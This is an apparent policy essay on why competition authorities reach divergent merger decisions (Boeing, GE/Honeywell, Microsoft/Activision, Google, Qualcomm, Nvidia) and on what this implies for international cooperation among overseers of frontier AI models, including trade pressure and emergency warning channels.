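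The two authorities followed the 1991 cooperation agreement closely. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible* (1997), they exchanged all the necessary notices. On June 26 the Commission sent the Americans its preliminary conclusions and asked the FTC to consider Europe's interest in competition for large civil aircraft. The FTC's chairman replied the same day that it would. Five days later the FTC voted 4 to 1 to let the merger proceed without conditions, FlightGlobal reported.

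The FTC and the Commission agreed that McDonnell Douglas had become a weak competitor in commercial aircraft. The FTC had interviewed more than forty airlines and found that the vast majority would no longer consider buying McDonnell Douglas jets. The Commission concluded that the company's commercial aircraft business was "no longer a real force in the market" by itself, and that only Boeing wanted to buy it.

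The FTC therefore concluded that the merger would not reduce competition. But the test under EU law at the time was whether a merger would strengthen a dominant position. Boeing already held 64% of the world's order backlog by value, and acquiring McDonnell Douglas would raise that to 70%. Boeing's share of the jets in service would rise from 60% to 84%, giving it close ties to many more airlines. The Commission also expected Boeing to benefit from McDonnell Douglas's military research and to gain more power over suppliers.

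Boeing had also signed 20-year contracts to be the only aircraft supplier to American Airlines, Delta and Continental. The FTC called these contracts "potentially troubling" but assessed the merger separately from them and promised to monitor their effects. The Commission saw the contracts as a sign of Boeing's dominance and thought the merger would help Boeing win more of them.

The FTC itself was divided. Mary Azcuenaga, the dissenting commissioner, thought that McDonnell Douglas still influenced bidding and that the merger was a "classic case for challenge" under American law. In *Antitrust Regulation Across National Borders*, the law professor Eleanor Fox (1998) argued that both authorities had applied their laws in good faith. The test under American law was whether customers would be worse off, while European law also took account of unfair advantages for dominant companies.

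American politicians criticized the European Commission more harshly. Boeing's chairman had said in May that the FTC should take the lead because the case affected American defense (Boeing, 1997). On July 22 the U.S. House of Representatives passed *H. Res. 191* (1997) by 416 votes to 2 (ProPublica, *House Vote 298*). The resolution accused the Commission of seeking an unfair advantage for Airbus, "a government-owned aircraft manufacturer", though state-owned companies held only about 42% of Airbus. The Senate had already condemned the Commission unanimously, and President Bill Clinton hinted at retaliation.

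Europe had an industrial interest too. *Clinton warns of Boeing trade war* (Harrison, 1997) reported that the Commission was trying to reopen a 1992 agreement with the United States on aircraft subsidies. The Commission's president denied any political motive, but competition lawyers in Brussels and Washington suspected that the wish to help Airbus had played some part.

At the last moment, Boeing offered to drop the exclusive contracts, and the Commission approved the deal in principle on July 23 (CNNfn's *EC clears Boeing's merger*, 1997). In the final decision a week later, Boeing promised not to enforce its exclusive rights and, with one exception, to sign no more such contracts until August 2007. It also agreed to keep the McDonnell Douglas jet business in a separate legal entity for ten years and to license patents from government-funded research to competitors.

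Airbus stayed in the market and delivered more jets than Boeing in every year from 2003 to 2011. This does not prove that the FTC was right, because Boeing had given up the contracts that worried the European Commission.

Damro and Guay (2012), in *Transatlantic Merger Relations*, write that the dispute spurred closer cooperation. In 1999 the two sides arranged to attend some of each other's hearings and meetings with companies, and set up a joint working group on mergers.

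### General Electric and Honeywell

In October 2000, General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell for more than $40 billion. GE made engines for large aircraft, and Honeywell made aircraft electronics, smaller engines and parts such as engine starters. Their products mostly complemented each other, so the case depended more on what GE would do with a wider range of products than on lost competition between the two companies.

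The US Justice Department accepted the deal in May 2001 on the condition that the companies sell Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and allow another company to service some of Honeywell's small engines. The European Commission prohibited the merger on July 3. It had never before blocked a merger between two American companies that the US authorities had accepted.

The case teams had been in regular contact, and each understood the other's argument. The Commission predicted that GE would offer airlines and aircraft makers a discount for buying engines and Honeywell equipment together. Competitors with fewer products could not match the discount, so they would lose sales and cut research, and GE could eventually raise its prices. GE also owned one of the largest aircraft leasing companies, which could insist on Honeywell parts in the planes it bought.

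The Justice Department thought discounts would help customers and doubted that large, well-funded competitors would give up. Its antitrust chief, Charles James, said after the decision that the antitrust laws "protect competition, not competitors". GE offered to sell several businesses but would not loosen its control over the leasing company enough to satisfy the Commission.

In December 2005, an EU court found that the Commission had not shown that GE would probably bundle the products, and that its analysis of engine starters was flawed. But the court upheld the prohibition because the companies' products overlapped in some markets, including engines for large regional jets. The American criticism of the bundling theory had been largely correct, but the ruling came more than four years after the deal collapsed.

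The transatlantic working group expanded its work after the prohibition and issued best practices in 2002. These encouraged the authorities to align their timetables, compare their theories of harm early and discuss remedies together. Damro (2011) argues in *Regulators, Firms and Information* that officials had their own reasons to want this cooperation, since opposite decisions make politicians more likely to intervene.

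The Commission also appointed a chief economist in 2003, and since May 2004 EU law has required it to ask whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, even if the merger creates no dominant company. The Commission's three court defeats in other merger cases in 2002 probably contributed more to these reforms than the dispute over GE.

### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed in January 2022 to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, for about $69 billion. The FTC sued to stop the deal that December. The CMA and the European Commission each reviewed the deal in depth and discussed it extensively with each other, according to *EU*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird on their opposite decisions.

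The two authorities agreed on most points. Neither thought Microsoft had a reason to withhold Activision's games from competing consoles. Both worried that Microsoft could keep the games for its own cloud gaming service. In cloud gaming, a game runs on a distant server, and the player needs only a screen and a connection. It made up only about 1% of game distribution worldwide, but both authorities wanted to protect the market while it was young.

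Microsoft offered free ten-year licenses. Under the version the Commission accepted, anyone in the European Economic Area with a license for an Activision game could stream it through any cloud service, and the service would pay nothing.

The CMA blocked the deal on April 26, 2023. It objected that the licenses suited services where people play games they have already bought, but not services that offer a catalog for a monthly fee. The UK offer also did not ensure that the games would work on operating systems other than Windows. Ten years seemed too short to the CMA, and someone would have to enforce the promises in a quickly changing market.

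The Commission cleared the deal on May 15, subject to the licenses. It had consulted other companies and concluded that the licenses would bring Activision's games to more services and devices than before. The Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said, "Where we diverged with the CMA was on remedies" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft UK Veto Versus EU Nod Poses Questions, Vestager Says*, 2023).

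The CMA and the Commission also disagreed about the market itself. According to ION Analytics' *EU and UK parallel reviews into Microsoft deal to buy Activision*, the CMA treated cloud gaming as a separate market in which Microsoft had a share of 60% to 70%. It thought streaming could seriously challenge consoles within five years. The Commission expected slower growth and did not consider cloud gaming a separate market. An authority that expects a market to change completely has more reason to distrust a promise written for today's business models.

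The two authorities also followed different procedures. Microsoft negotiated with the Commission early and adjusted its offer after two rounds of consultation, but the CMA would not discuss remedies until it had published provisional findings. The European offer may have been somewhat broader as a result, but that does not explain the opposite decisions, because the CMA said publicly that the broader version was inadequate too.

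Microsoft appealed in the UK, and in July an American judge refused to halt the deal. In August Microsoft proposed a different deal to the CMA, in which the French publisher Ubisoft would buy the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area. The CMA cleared it on October 13, and it closed the same day. The FTC dropped its case in 2025.

The CMA changed its approach afterwards. In November 2023 it proposed discussing remedies earlier in its in-depth reviews, according to Covington's *Divergent Outcomes in 2023 Merger Cases*. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* reports that after a review in 2025 the CMA also dropped its long-standing preference for structural remedies, which brought it closer to the Commission. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, the UK regime ended only one merger (Compass Lexecon, 2026). The Microsoft case was not the only reason for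 these changes, since the British government had also been pressing the CMA to support economic growth.

### How often the UK and the EU diverge

The Commission and the CMA have reviewed many of the same mergers since the UK left the EU's system at the end of 2020. How often they have disagreed depends on what counts as a disagreement.

*Loss of Potential Competition, Ecosystems, and AI* (Forbes and Hughes, 2024) examines 36 mergers that both authorities had assessed by September 2024. The authorities agreed about the effect on competition in 28 of them, although in six of those they did so at different stages of review. They disagreed in the other eight (22%).

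LexisNexis' *Trends in EU/UK parallel investigations post-Brexit* covers 39 cases up to the end of 2024 and uses a broader definition, which includes some cases where the authorities merely required different remedies. Outcomes differed in 14 cases, or 36%. (The LexisNexis text prints 56%, because it divides by the 25 cases that ended the same way.)

Easy cases raise the rate of agreement, since 16 of those 25 were mergers that both authorities cleared unconditionally after an initial review. In another 16 of the 39 cases, at least one authority demanded remedies or prohibited the deal. Outcomes differed in nine of these, though LexisNexis classifies only four of the nine as clear splits.

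The rate of disagreement also varies a lot from year to year. Linklaters' *Is breaking up that hard to do?* found four substantive disagreements in the first 20 cases, only two of which concerned the same international markets. In the year to February 2024, the authorities reached the same headline result in six of eleven cases (Linklaters' *Platypus / Rhino*, 2024). With so few cases, two or three unusual mergers can change the rate considerably.

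### Which disagreements cooperation can reduce

Authorities sometimes disagree because they are assessing different markets. The CMA cleared Amazon's purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, but Amazon dropped the deal after the Commission objected. Forbes and Hughes note that robots accounted for only 5% of vacuum cleaner sales in the UK, compared with 10% to 20% in some other European countries. Amazon therefore had less to gain from hiding competing robots on its British website. Authorities cannot remove a difference like this by cooperating, and they should not try to.

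Authorities can also receive different evidence about the same market. In 2022 the Commission accepted remedies for a merger between Cargotec and Konecranes, which make cargo-handling equipment, but the CMA effectively blocked it. According to Linklaters, the CMA's final report suggests that customers and potential buyers gave the two authorities different feedback on the remedies. Cooperation can help most with this problem, since authorities could ask customers and competitors for their own waivers at the start, send out the same questions and interview the most important witnesses together.

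Differences in law are much harder to remove. In the Boeing case, more meetings would not have changed European law on dominance. Officials can warn each other that their laws may lead to different results, and over the years they can persuade legislators to bring the laws closer together, but they cannot get the laws changed during a merger review.

Forecasts fall in between. If authorities share data, they can at least find out which assumption they disagree on, such as how fast cloud gaming will grow or whether GE would gain from a discount. But they may still have to guess. The Commission prohibited the travel site Booking from buying the flight seller eTraveli, while the CMA cleared the purchase. Forbes and Hughes doubt that facts explain the difference. The authorities seem to have given similar evidence different weight.

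An authority's trust in companies' promises depends partly on experience. One that has watched companies evade their commitments will want a business sold instead. Authorities can exchange records of which commitments worked and share the cost of monitoring new ones. The CMA's recent change suggests that attitudes can change, but it took a policy review, and case teams could not have achieved it by talking to each other.

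### Why one prohibition can stop a merger everywhere

A merger changes who owns a company, and a company cannot easily have one owner in Britain and another in the rest of the world. If the buyer completes a deal that an authority has prohibited, the authority can fine it and order it to sell what it bought. According to Harrison, Boeing risked a fine of 10% of its turnover, and officials in Brussels talked of seizing new jets on delivery to European customers. Few large companies would give up the European market to complete a purchase.

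The authority's legal power matters too. Microsoft was prepared to go ahead with the deal despite the FTC's opposition, because the FTC first had to persuade a court. But Microsoft warned shareholders that a British prohibition could end the deal.

Companies can sometimes save a merger by separating the part that causes the problem. Microsoft did this with streaming rights. When the French water and waste companies Veolia and Suez merged, the CMA required the sale of Suez's UK waste business but let the rest of the deal stand. GE had no comparable option because it sold the same engines and parts worldwide.

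When every authority has a veto, mistaken prohibitions become more likely and mistaken approvals less likely. Suppose five authorities review a harmless merger, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the merger is instead harmful and each authority has a 30% chance of missing the problem, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

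In practice, authorities' mistakes are correlated, because they read the same documents and often use the same economic theories. Closer cooperation probably makes it rarer for one authority to mistakenly block something the others would allow, but it may also make them more likely to all miss the same problem.

### When one overseer restricts an AI model and another allows it

A restriction on a frontier AI model usually has a narrower effect than a merger prohibition, because a developer that hosts its model can withdraw it from one country alone. The main exception is an order from the developer's home government, which could stop the company from offering the model anywhere. If even one country lets a developer publish the model's weights, people can download them in countries that would have restricted the model.

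| Decision | If one authority wrongly blocks | If one authority wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | The deal often dies everywhere | Others can still block it |
| Model on the developer's servers | Customers in that country lose access | Harm can spread abroad until the developer withdraws the model |
| Publication of a model's weights | The weights may still come out elsewhere | People everywhere can copy the model, and nobody can recall it |

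The risk is correspondingly higher for published weights. Suppose a developer could publish a dangerous model from any of five countries, and each country's overseer has an independent 30% chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one allows publication is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Mistakes also have different consequences in AI oversight than in merger control. A wrongly blocked merger may never return, because financing expires and the target finds another buyer. A wrongly restricted AI model can go back on sale as soon as the overseer lifts the order, although researchers and security staff go without a useful tool in the meantime. A wrongly allowed merger typically raises prices or slows innovation, and a later government can try to break up the company. A wrongly allowed model may cause no harm, or it may help someone shut down a hospital network or make a biological weapon.

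An overseer can compare these losses with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and *B* the benefit that people would lose to the restriction if the model were safe. A restriction is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the preventable harm is twenty times the lost benefit, the overseer should restrict the model once the probability of danger passes 1 in 21, or about 5%.

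But a restriction by a single country might prevent only a tenth of the damage if people elsewhere can still use the model to attack its hospitals. The preventable harm is then twice the lost benefit, and the threshold rises to one in three. An overseer acting alone could therefore reasonably allow a model that several overseers together should restrict. Two overseers who agree completely about the danger could also reach opposite decisions because one has a larger market or more control over the developer.

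Nobody can measure *L* precisely for a new model, so the rule will not settle a real dispute. But it does show what overseers should ask each other when they disagree: how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, and how much of it a restriction would stop. The rule also favors short restrictions. A six-week pause is much less of a burden than an indefinite ban, so an overseer can justify the pause on weaker evidence if it uses the time to run more tests.

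### The case for some divergence

Disagreement between authorities can reveal mistakes. When the Justice Department rejected the bundling theory in the GE case, the Commission had to defend its reasoning against an expert critic as well as the company. GE's appeal would have tested that reasoning anyway, but the department's position showed that the objections were more than a losing party's complaint. If the department had deferred to the Commission, fewer people might have questioned the theory before the Commission used it again.

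Different decisions can also let researchers compare remedies. Since October 2023, Activision's games have reached cloud services under free licenses in the European Economic Area and through Ubisoft in most other places. Researchers could check which arrangement brought the games to more services, although differences between the markets would complicate the comparison.

When competition authorities reach opposite decisions on a merger, they can seldom compare the results, because a prohibition usually leaves no merged company to observe. Nobody will ever know whether GE would have driven out its competitors if it had bought Honeywell. Authorities overseeing AI are better placed to learn from one another. If the UK allows a hosted model and the EU delays it by three months, both can watch what British users do with it. Depending on whether anything goes wrong, the UK can then tighten its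 rules or the EU can lift its restriction.

This works only if the harm would appear quickly, stay mostly within the country that allowed the model, and stop when the developer withdraws it. A chatbot that gives poor financial advice would probably qualify. A model that can break into well-defended networks would not, because its victims may live in the country that blocked it. A model with published weights would not qualify either, because it would soon be in every country, leaving none for comparison.

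Overseers should try to agree about those dangers before release. They can differ on the rest, provided that each publishes its reasons and says what evidence would change its mind. The CMA's long public decision on Microsoft showed outsiders exactly which promises it distrusted and why. An AI overseer may have to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it can still say whether it disagrees with its counterpart about the test results, the law, the forecast or the developer's safeguards.

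## When governments intervene

Competition officials may be unable to cooperate even on a case they agree about if their governments treat it as a trade or security matter. In 1997 President Clinton hinted at retaliation over the Boeing case, but none followed once the company settled. Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly threatened the EU with tariffs over technology cases, and China's scrutiny of American chip mergers has often tracked its trade disputes with Washington.

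### The Google advertising case

Google supplies tools to websites that sell advertising space and to advertisers that buy it, and runs the exchange where they trade. The European Commission concluded that Google had used this position to favor its own services. According to Business Today's *Trump calls €2.95 bn EU fine on Google ‘unfair’, signals trade retaliation* (2025), the Commission delayed fining Google in early September 2025 after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, warned that a fine could fuel Trump's threats of tariffs on European cars.

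The delay lasted only days. On September 5 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and said that selling part of the business appeared to be the only way to end the conflict of interest. Trump replied that he might have to start a Section 301 proceeding to "nullify" the penalties. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. As DW explains, Trump came to rely on it after the Supreme Court struck down most of his 2025 tariffs.

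While Trump was calling the European case discriminatory, his Justice Department was asking a court in Virginia to break up the same Google business. Kirkwood (2026) points out in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* that the two cases overlapped substantially. American and European antitrust lawyers therefore wanted much the same remedy.

The threats soon went beyond tariffs on goods. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused European regulators of "discriminatory and harassing" treatment of American companies. Fortune (2025) reported that USTR raised the possibility of fees on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral among the companies USTR named.

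In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Washington was talking with the Commission "really for the first time ever" about the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest technology platforms. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes the remark but sets out how the United States could retaliate if the talks failed.

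They ran into trouble within three months. On July 16 the Commission ordered Google to open parts of Android to competing AI assistants and to share search data with rivals, according to PPC Land. Five days later, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). On July 23 the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026).

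The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. He predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). USTR does not appear to have published a notice formally opening the investigation, and the investigation itself would take months.

The threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google, but they may have had more influence on whether it orders a sale. Google proposed changes to its conduct in November 2025, and in March 2026 the Commission gave itself more time to assess them. It was still assessing them in September, when Judge Leonie Brinkema refused the Justice Department's request for a breakup. Crofts (2026) writes in *Google's US adtech win gives EU new remedy headache* that the Commission could then accept a similar solution or insist on a sale and risk a backlash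 from Washington.

Anthony Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, called it a hard case regardless of transatlantic relations. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation, though The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad tech* is skeptical of it. Google runs its advertising tools as a single global system, and some complainants privately doubt that anyone could carve out and sell a European part. The brief delay in September 2025 is better evidence of political influence, because a trade commissioner's warning about cars has nothing to do with the merits of an advertising case.

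That warning also shows how trade pressure works. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026) quotes trade specialist Yan Guangpu, who observes that Section 301 typically moves a dispute into other areas of trade, so European exporters with no connection to technology may be penalized over a technology case. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby against the case. A fine on an American AI developer could have the same effect, even if nobody in Washington disputed the safety findings.

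### The FTC's warning to technology companies

The US government has also pressured the companies themselves. On August 21, 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen of them, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The FTC said the letters concerned foreign laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which in Ferguson's view encourage companies to censor Americans or weaken their security. If a company promises its customers encryption and then weakens it at a foreign government's demand, the FTC may treat that as deception.

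*FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FTC chair's warning extends to companies that apply policies designed for foreign laws to users in the United States. The warning is narrower than the blocking statutes of the 1970s and 1980s, because a company may still obey European law in Europe. The risk arises when a company adopts one policy worldwide because it is cheaper.

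Many AI developers would be in that position. If the AI Office persuaded a developer to retrain a model so that it refused more questions about hacking, Americans would probably get the retrained model too. The FTC could argue that they had received a less useful product than advertised. The argument would be weak if the developer had announced the change, and it would not apply to better containment of agents inside a laboratory. But a developer that wants to avoid an investigation might still prefer a filter for European accounts only, even if retraining would be safer.

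The FTC's interest in AI safety has since become less clear. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported in September that the FTC had opened a sweeping investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report rests on an anonymous senior official, and Trump had praised the industry's ability to police itself only days before. If the report is correct, the FTC is more willing to examine these companies than the White House's AI Action Plan suggested. It would also be investigating the same two developers as the AI Office, and the two agencies could discuss timing or ask the companies for waivers. However, the FTC's leaders might not want to be seen helping Brussels.

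### Chinese merger review

In October 2016 the American chip designer Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and contactless payments. The deal needed approval from nine authorities, and by early 2018 all but China's had approved it. The Chinese government was then moving merger review from the commerce ministry to a new body, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). In April, at the ministry's request, Qualcomm withdrew its application and filed again. On July 6, American tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect. The merger agreement expired on July 25 without a Chinese decision, and Qualcomm paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

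SAMR said it regretted the outcome and had been willing to keep talking. It said the deal might have harmed competition and Qualcomm's latest proposals did not solve the problem. The Chinese government denied any connection with the trade dispute. The competition concerns were at least plausible, because the European Commission had also demanded commitments before clearing the deal, including a promise to keep the companies' chips working with competitors' products for eight years.

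Critics saw the delay as retaliation, and some evidence for that view emerged later. In December 2018, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Buenos Aires, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm proposed it again, which Qualcomm did not do. If this American account of a private conversation is accurate, China's president was offering to settle a question that SAMR had described as a matter of competition law.

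The Nvidia case centered on a merger remedy. In April 2020 SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers with graphics processors and Mellanox products on fair terms. From October 2022, US export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the US tightened its chip controls again. On September 15, 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of the 2020 approval.

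SAMR did not say which conditions Nvidia had broken, and Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. American and Chinese trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid the same day, so critics read the announcement as a bargaining move. If SAMR was objecting that Nvidia had stopped supplying certain chips, the company faced a true conflict, since American law forbade what the Chinese remedy required. SAMR could fairly reply that it had imposed the condition before the export controls existed, and that Chinese customers had lost the protection its approval had depended on.

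Trump and Xi reached a truce soon afterwards. On November 1 the White House announced that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust investigations. A government can have good legal grounds for a case and still use it as leverage in negotiations. But once it has agreed to drop a case in a trade deal, other countries will find it harder to believe that its next case is only about competition.

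### Did officials keep cooperating?

The best evidence that they did comes from another chip deal. Synopsys, an American company that makes software for designing chips, agreed in 2024 to buy its competitor Ansys for about $35 billion. The Commission and the CMA accepted the sale of several overlapping software businesses to a single buyer, Keysight. In May 2025, four months into Trump's second term, the FTC accepted the same sales to the same buyer.

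SAMR also required the companies to sell these businesses and to make promises to Chinese customers about existing contracts. But it did not approve the deal until July 14, less than two weeks after Washington lifted a short-lived ban on selling chip design software to China. Politics probably affected the timing of SAMR's decision, but it had little visible effect on what the companies had to sell.

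This does not prove that officials were in close contact. Synopsys had good reason to offer each authority the same package, and the Commission had finished its review before Trump returned to office. Mergers are also the easiest cases for authorities to cooperate on.

The evidence from the Google case is weaker. McDermott's *The saga continues* reports that when the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, announced the fine, she said it was in everyone's interest to reach a joint outcome on both sides of the Atlantic. The Justice Department was then seeking a similar remedy, but its case dated from 2023, and nothing public shows whether the two teams kept talking after Trump's threats. Officials have little reason to publicize contacts that their political superiors might dislike, so the lack of public evidence does not show that the contacts stopped. On this record, routine merger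 work survived the disputes, but it is unknown whether cooperation survived in the cases that angered governments most.

### Political positions on AI in late 2026

Trump's position on AI rules, or at least his emphasis, shifted during November 2026. Early in the month, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These statements leave room for cooperation on specific dangers, but little room for a foreign regulator to fine or restrict an American developer.

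The US government does not seem to have commented publicly on the Commission's expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but its response to the Google decisions suggests what it might say. In July Greer called the Commission's orders on Android and search a "de facto forced technology transfer". The AI Office should expect the same accusation, because it can ask evaluators to examine a developer's model weights, which are worth more to a competitor than search data. It could weaken the accusation by having evaluators work on the developer's premises and take no copies.

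Governments have also begun to restrict AI exports, which could limit what a developer may show a foreign overseer. In June 2026, the European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Later that month, Combs reported growing criticism of the White House's push to limit the newest models (*Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026).

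China proposed its own controls on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad but could still serve foreign users through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including technology released as open source. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. Under such rules, a foreign institute could probably still test a Chinese model over the internet, but a developer might need a license to send the institute unpublished weights.

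The United States and China also disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice at talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers catch up.

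This dispute could make joint testing harder. An institute that sends a model thousands of difficult questions also collects thousands of answers, and the developer might worry about who will keep them. A testing agreement could address this concern by limiting who stores the answers and forbidding anyone to train models on them.

### Will states compete over AI rules?

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, offers a theory that fits much of this record. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their national interests, and companies try to benefit from this competition, sometimes by capturing the rules. Everyone then has to choose between two risks. If rules vary, companies can exploit the most lenient country, which Lancieri calls regulatory arbitrage. If every country insists on its own strict rules, regulation fragments. Countries with similar interests may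 form clubs to harmonize their rules, but differing interests and high stakes make even this difficult and push states toward isolation.

Companies have acted strategically. After Trump threatened the EU for fining Google, a Google spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company appreciated the administration's engagement. AI developers can also choose where to cooperate, as Anthropic did when it refused to submit a model to the British institute.

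US trade pressure over digital rules also reaches countries much smaller than the EU. In April, Greer told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea already has an AI law that covers foreign developers, and Australia is planning one. Each could reasonably fear that its first serious case against an American company would end up in a trade negotiation.

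The theory explains the daily work of enforcement less well, because it concerns how states design their rules. Authorities with different rules can still cooperate on a case, as they did over Synopsys. The evidence also only partly supports the idea of clubs. The EU and the UK, whose interests are close, signed their competition agreement, but it does not cover AI safety. The United States has closer security ties with Europe than with China, but it has still threatened Europe over technology rules.

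On a modified version of Lancieri's argument, states compete most when a decision moves money or technology from one country to another, such as a large fine or an order to share data or supply chips. A warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers moves neither, so political disputes should disrupt cooperation on such warnings less. Overseers have hardly begun to exchange warnings about AI, so there is too little evidence to confirm this.

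### Designs that could withstand pressure

One way governments have tried to protect cooperation from politics is to give technical staff their own channel, separate from diplomacy. The 2024 memorandum between the British and American AI institutes survived the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal, and a year later the British institute was testing OpenAI's newest models. This is only modest evidence that a separate channel works, because OpenAI, not the US government, provided the access. The channel also gives little protection if political officials control the people who use it, which is a real risk at the American center, given its reported ties to the White House. However, such a channel costs almost nothing to set up and needs no new law.

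Independent authorities are harder for a government to direct, but formal independence has limits. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the chairman of the CMA with a former head of Amazon's UK business, and in March Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The AI Office does not have even formal independence, because it is a department of the Commission. The commissioners who would approve a large fine include the one responsible for trade, which is how a warning about cars could delay the Google decision.

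A separate EU agency for AI would reduce this risk, though legislators would need years to create it. Courts already offer some of the same protection. Judge Brinkema rejected the Justice Department's remedy on legal grounds, and Google lost its appeal against the EU's Android fine in 2026 despite American pressure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission can make better use of that protection by publishing its reasons, because a decision that departs from them to please a foreign government is easier to challenge in court.

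Narrowing the subject may work better than changing the institution. Under a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met almost every year until the end of the Cold War, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and neither gained an advantage from the talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Within a month, the United States had tightened its chip controls and SAMR had opened the Nvidia case. Neither move conflicted with the understanding, which didn't require either side to give up anything or let anyone inspect its systems. For the same reason, it offers little assurance that either country will keep to it.

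For frontier AI, a narrow agreement could cover agents that break into foreign computers, theft of model weights, and models that give serious help with biological weapons. It should leave out distillation, market access and content rules, on which the governments openly disagree. An overseer would, however, get no help with many legitimate concerns, such as a model that manipulates its users. The AI Office would still have to pursue those with its own powers.

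Emergency contacts cost less than any other protection, but they are also the easiest to ignore. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A phone line between senior politicians is most likely to fail in a crisis because refusing to answer sends a political message. Duty officers at each country's cybersecurity center attract less attention, and they can send a written warning that the other side can act on without replying. Governments could agree in advance that such a warning is not an admission of fault and will not affect any trade or enforcement case.

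An emergency channel on a narrow subject would probably have survived every dispute described here, but it would not have protected the Commission from retaliation over a fine. The AI Office can reduce that danger by keeping its handling of emergency warnings separate from its work on fines. If American officials expect every incident report they send to Brussels to become evidence for a penalty, they will send fewer. The office could promise to use foreign warnings only to limit the damage, and to demand any evidence it needs for a fine from the developer.

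## Building a network of authorities

Linking ten AI overseers through bilateral agreements would require 45 agreements, one for each pair, and a binding agreement can take years. Competition authorities faced the same problem in the 1990s, as dozens of countries adopted competition laws. Governments considered a worldwide agreement, while the authorities set up an informal network.

### Why trade ministers could not agree

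The idea of a world agreement on competition is decades old. According to *WTO and competition policy*, a summary from Australia's foreign ministry, the Havana Charter of 1947 would have let an International Trade Organization investigate anticompetitive practices. The organization was never created. In 1996, World Trade Organization (WTO) ministers meeting in Singapore set up a working group on trade and competition, which the EU hoped would lead to a binding agreement.

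In Doha in 2001, ministers gave the working group the modest task of clarifying core principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, rules on hardcore cartels, voluntary cooperation, and help for developing countries that were building competition authorities. Negotiations could begin only if every member agreed at the next ministerial conference, in Cancún in September 2003, on how to conduct them. According to the WTO, members did not reach consensus, and they dropped the subject in August 2004. Müller and Sporysheva note that the working group has been inactive since.

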